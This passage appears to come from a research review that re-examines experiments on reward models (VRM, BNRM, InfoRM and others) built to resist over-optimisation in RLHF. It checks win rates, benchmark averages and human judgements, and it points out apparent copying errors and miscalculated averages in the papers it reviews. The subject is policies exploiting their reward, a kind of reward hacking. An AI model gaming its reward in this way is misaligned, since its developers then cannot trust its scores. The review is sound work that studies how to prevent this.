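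On Qwen3-8B, VRM's raw AlpacaEval win rate was 3.4 points higher than ordinary PPO's, but its length-controlled rate was 3.3 points lower. Controlling for length added 10.6 points to ordinary PPO's rate and only 3.9 to VRM's. This suggests that ordinary PPO's answers were much shorter than the reference model's, and also shorter than VRM's. GPT-4o may have chosen VRM's answers more often partly because they were longer, which would explain why VRM lost its lead after the correction.

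If ordinary PPO made the answers too brief, the longer ones may have been more complete rather than padded. Correcting for length would then hide some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues report neither average lengths nor examples, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

Chance could also explain both changes on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to 2.5 points. Differences of 3.3 and 3.4 points are within the normal range of that error, but 10.6 points is not. These standard errors account only for the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues give one result per method, so we can't tell from these results how much another training run would differ.

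The Arena-Hard figures for ordinary PPO on Qwen3-8B may contain copying errors. The raw rate of 60.4% also appears in the row for Selective DPO, and the style-controlled rate of 71.9% in the row for DPO. Correcting for style raised ordinary PPO's rate by 11.5 points, but no other method's rate on this policy by more than 1.1. Until Liu and colleagues confirm the two numbers, VRM's apparent gain of 23.6 points on Arena-Hard is unreliable. For Qwen3-8B, that leaves VRM's mixed results on AlpacaEval and its gain of 0.14 on MT-Bench.

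The judge, GPT-4o, may also share biases with the training labels, because GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company, labelled UltraFeedback. Human comparisons of the two Qwen2.5-7B policies would show whether the gain there holds with human judges too.

None of these results measures over-optimisation directly. Liu and colleagues don't plot a gold reward against training time or KL divergence. They also don't report how far the two policies moved during training, or how well the starting policies scored. VRM's policy could have done better because its reward was harder to exploit, because VRM ranked ordinary answers more accurately, or because one reward had a larger scale and trained its policy faster. The experiments also don't compare VRM with InfoRM, BNRM or an ensemble.

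### Policies trained with BNRM

Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks with known answers. The averages they report for the other methods don't match the individual scores. The reward model labelled "SK" in the table is probably the Skywork BT model from which they built this version of BNRM.

| Reward used for PPO | Llama 3.1 Instruct, printed | Llama 3.1 Instruct, recalculated | Llama 3 SFT, printed | Llama 3 SFT, recalculated |
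|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% | 62.1% |
| SK | 63.3% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 62.8% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 67.4% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
| BNRM | 75.0% | 75.0% | 62.3% | 62.3% |

BNRM's averages are correct, but those of the starting policies and every rival method are 4 to 7 points too low. The ICML version therefore reports that BNRM gained 12.2 and 6.6 points over the two starting policies, but the gains calculated from its own rows are 7.5 and 0.2. On the second policy, four of the five rival methods averaged between 62.6% and 63.9%, higher than BNRM.

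Almost all of the 7.5-point average gain on the first policy came from two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, which tests reading comprehension. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 0.6 points.

PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy the answers to two fifths of the TriviaQA questions. A change in how the policy formats its answers more likely explains the gain, since automatic scoring often depends on format. The policy's starting score of 32.6% also looks low, since the other policy, which is generally weaker, scored 48.5%. With that weaker policy, BNRM improved instruction-following by 7.5 points but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion of short passages.

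Two further tests compared the first policy's answers to Arena-Hard prompts before and after training. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer in 50% of comparisons, the starting policy's in 22%, and neither in the rest. Two experts with PhD backgrounds compared 50 random pairs without knowing which policy wrote which answer.

| Judge | Prefers trained policy | Tie | Prefers starting policy |
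|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Second expert | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The first expert's judgements come to 26 wins and 21 losses, which could easily be chance. The second expert's 25 wins and 10 losses are stronger evidence of an improvement. These human judgements are valuable because they don't depend on another reward model. However, the opponent was the untrained starting policy, which a policy trained against a BT model might have beaten just as often. The test therefore supports the claim that PPO with BNRM can improve answers, but it doesn't compare BNRM with a BT model.

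### InfoRM and the KL penalty

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports more extensive policy experiments with InfoRM. They used reward models trained on Anthropic's human comparisons and PPO with four base models. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies, seeing each pair of answers in both orders to reduce position bias. The table gives InfoRM's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, against BT policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The InfoRM policies were trained without one.

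| Base model | BT without penalty, helpfulness prompts | BT without penalty, harmfulness prompts | BT with penalty, helpfulness prompts | BT with penalty, harmfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.6 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.7 | 63.8 | 47.4 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | −2.2 |

InfoRM beat the BT model by a wide margin when neither policy had a KL penalty. But developers normally use one, and with the penalty the BT policies matched InfoRM on harmfulness prompts. The penalty made two of the BT policies do worse against InfoRM on helpfulness prompts, presumably because it also prevented useful changes. On datasets not used in training, InfoRM's margin over BT with the penalty was similarly larger for general instructions (25 to 48 points on AlpacaFarm) than for risky ones (−4 to 15 points on PKU-SafeRLHF).

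A weaker penalty might have preserved more of the BT policy's helpfulness while still preventing most of the damage on harmful prompts. The fairest comparison would therefore use the penalty that works best for each reward model. The mix of training prompts also matters. When the researchers used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmfulness prompts, InfoRM beat the KL-penalised BT policy by 29.5 points on helpfulness and 33.0 on harmfulness.

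With its distance penalty added, InfoRM also beat the penalised BT policies on all four prompt sets. With Llama 3, its margin on harmfulness prompts rose from −2.2 to 23.3 points. The comparison measures the combined effect of InfoRM and the distance penalty, since the researchers didn't apply the same penalty to a BT model, where distance is a less reliable sign of over-optimisation.

The researchers also measured win rates against the starting policy throughout training. The BT policies got much worse late in training, while the InfoRM policies held their gains on helpfulness prompts and declined somewhat on harmfulness prompts. This is good evidence that InfoRM delays or reduces over-optimisation. The researchers compared the policies by training step rather than by KL divergence, so slower movement away from the starting policy could explain part of the delay. It couldn't easily explain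 all of the delay, because the InfoRM policies also reached higher win rates.

InfoRM's advantage in policy training is much larger than its gains of 1 to 4 points on RewardBench would suggest. This fits the other evidence that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of PPO results.

### Comparing the studies

The following table brings together the main tests. It lists the PPO and best-of-n experiments first, then the accuracy tests of SMORM and CausalRM.

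| Reward model | Training data and backbone | Optimisation | Check on quality | Outcome against BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRM | UltraFeedback with GPT-4 labels; Qwen3 4B | PPO, two policies | GPT-4o | Better on nine of ten measures, but worse on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Qwen3-8B |
| BNRM | 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback; Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Best-of-n, up to 405 samples | 7B reward model trained on the same dataset | Higher gold reward |
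| BNRM | Skywork comparisons; Llama 3.1 8B | PPO, two policies | Eight benchmarks with known answers | 7.4 points better on one policy and 0.5 worse on the other, if "SK" is a BT model |
| InfoRM | Anthropic's human comparisons; four 7B and 8B models | PPO, four policies | GPT-4 | Much better without a KL penalty; with one for BT, much better on helpfulness and about equal on harmfulness |
| SMORM | 400,000 comparisons plus attribute scores; 2B model | None | RewardBench | 72.8 compared with 68.2 |
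| CausalRM | Comparisons of solutions to mathematical problems | None | Held-out comparisons | 70.1% compared with 67.9% |

The table omits Fang and colleagues' reward models with anchor labels because their gains are especially hard to attribute to their design. Some of the improvement may come from what the model that supplied the labels had already learned. SMORM's attribute scores raise the same problem, so a fairer baseline would be a BT model that also learned from those scores. This is less of a concern for VRM, since removing its supervision barely changed its accuracy.

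Differences in tuning affect the BNRM results most. Duan and colleagues trained BNRM with a higher learning rate, and they chose its KL coefficient by accuracy on the same four datasets they used to compare the methods. This choice gives BNRM a small advantage, because the best-scoring setting will owe some of its lead to luck. Liu and colleagues don't describe a search over settings for either VRM or ordinary PPO, so an unsuitable learning rate or KL coefficient could have held back ordinary PPO, the baseline.

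The backbones also limit what the results imply for current systems. Most of the experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. The improvements in accuracy shrank as the BT baseline got stronger, and the improvements in resistance to over-optimisation may shrink too. Only the VRM experiments used a Qwen3 reward model, and they did not measure gold reward.

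Researchers other than its developers have also tested InfoRM. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, it was more accurate than a BT model on RewardBench in every setting, but policies trained with it were no better than the starting policies. In Yang and colleagues' study of CausalRM, it was slightly less accurate than a BT model on mathematical problems. Both groups were presenting rival methods, so they had less reason to find the best settings for InfoRM than for their own. The same applies to the BT baselines in the papers that introduced VRM, BNRM and InfoRM.
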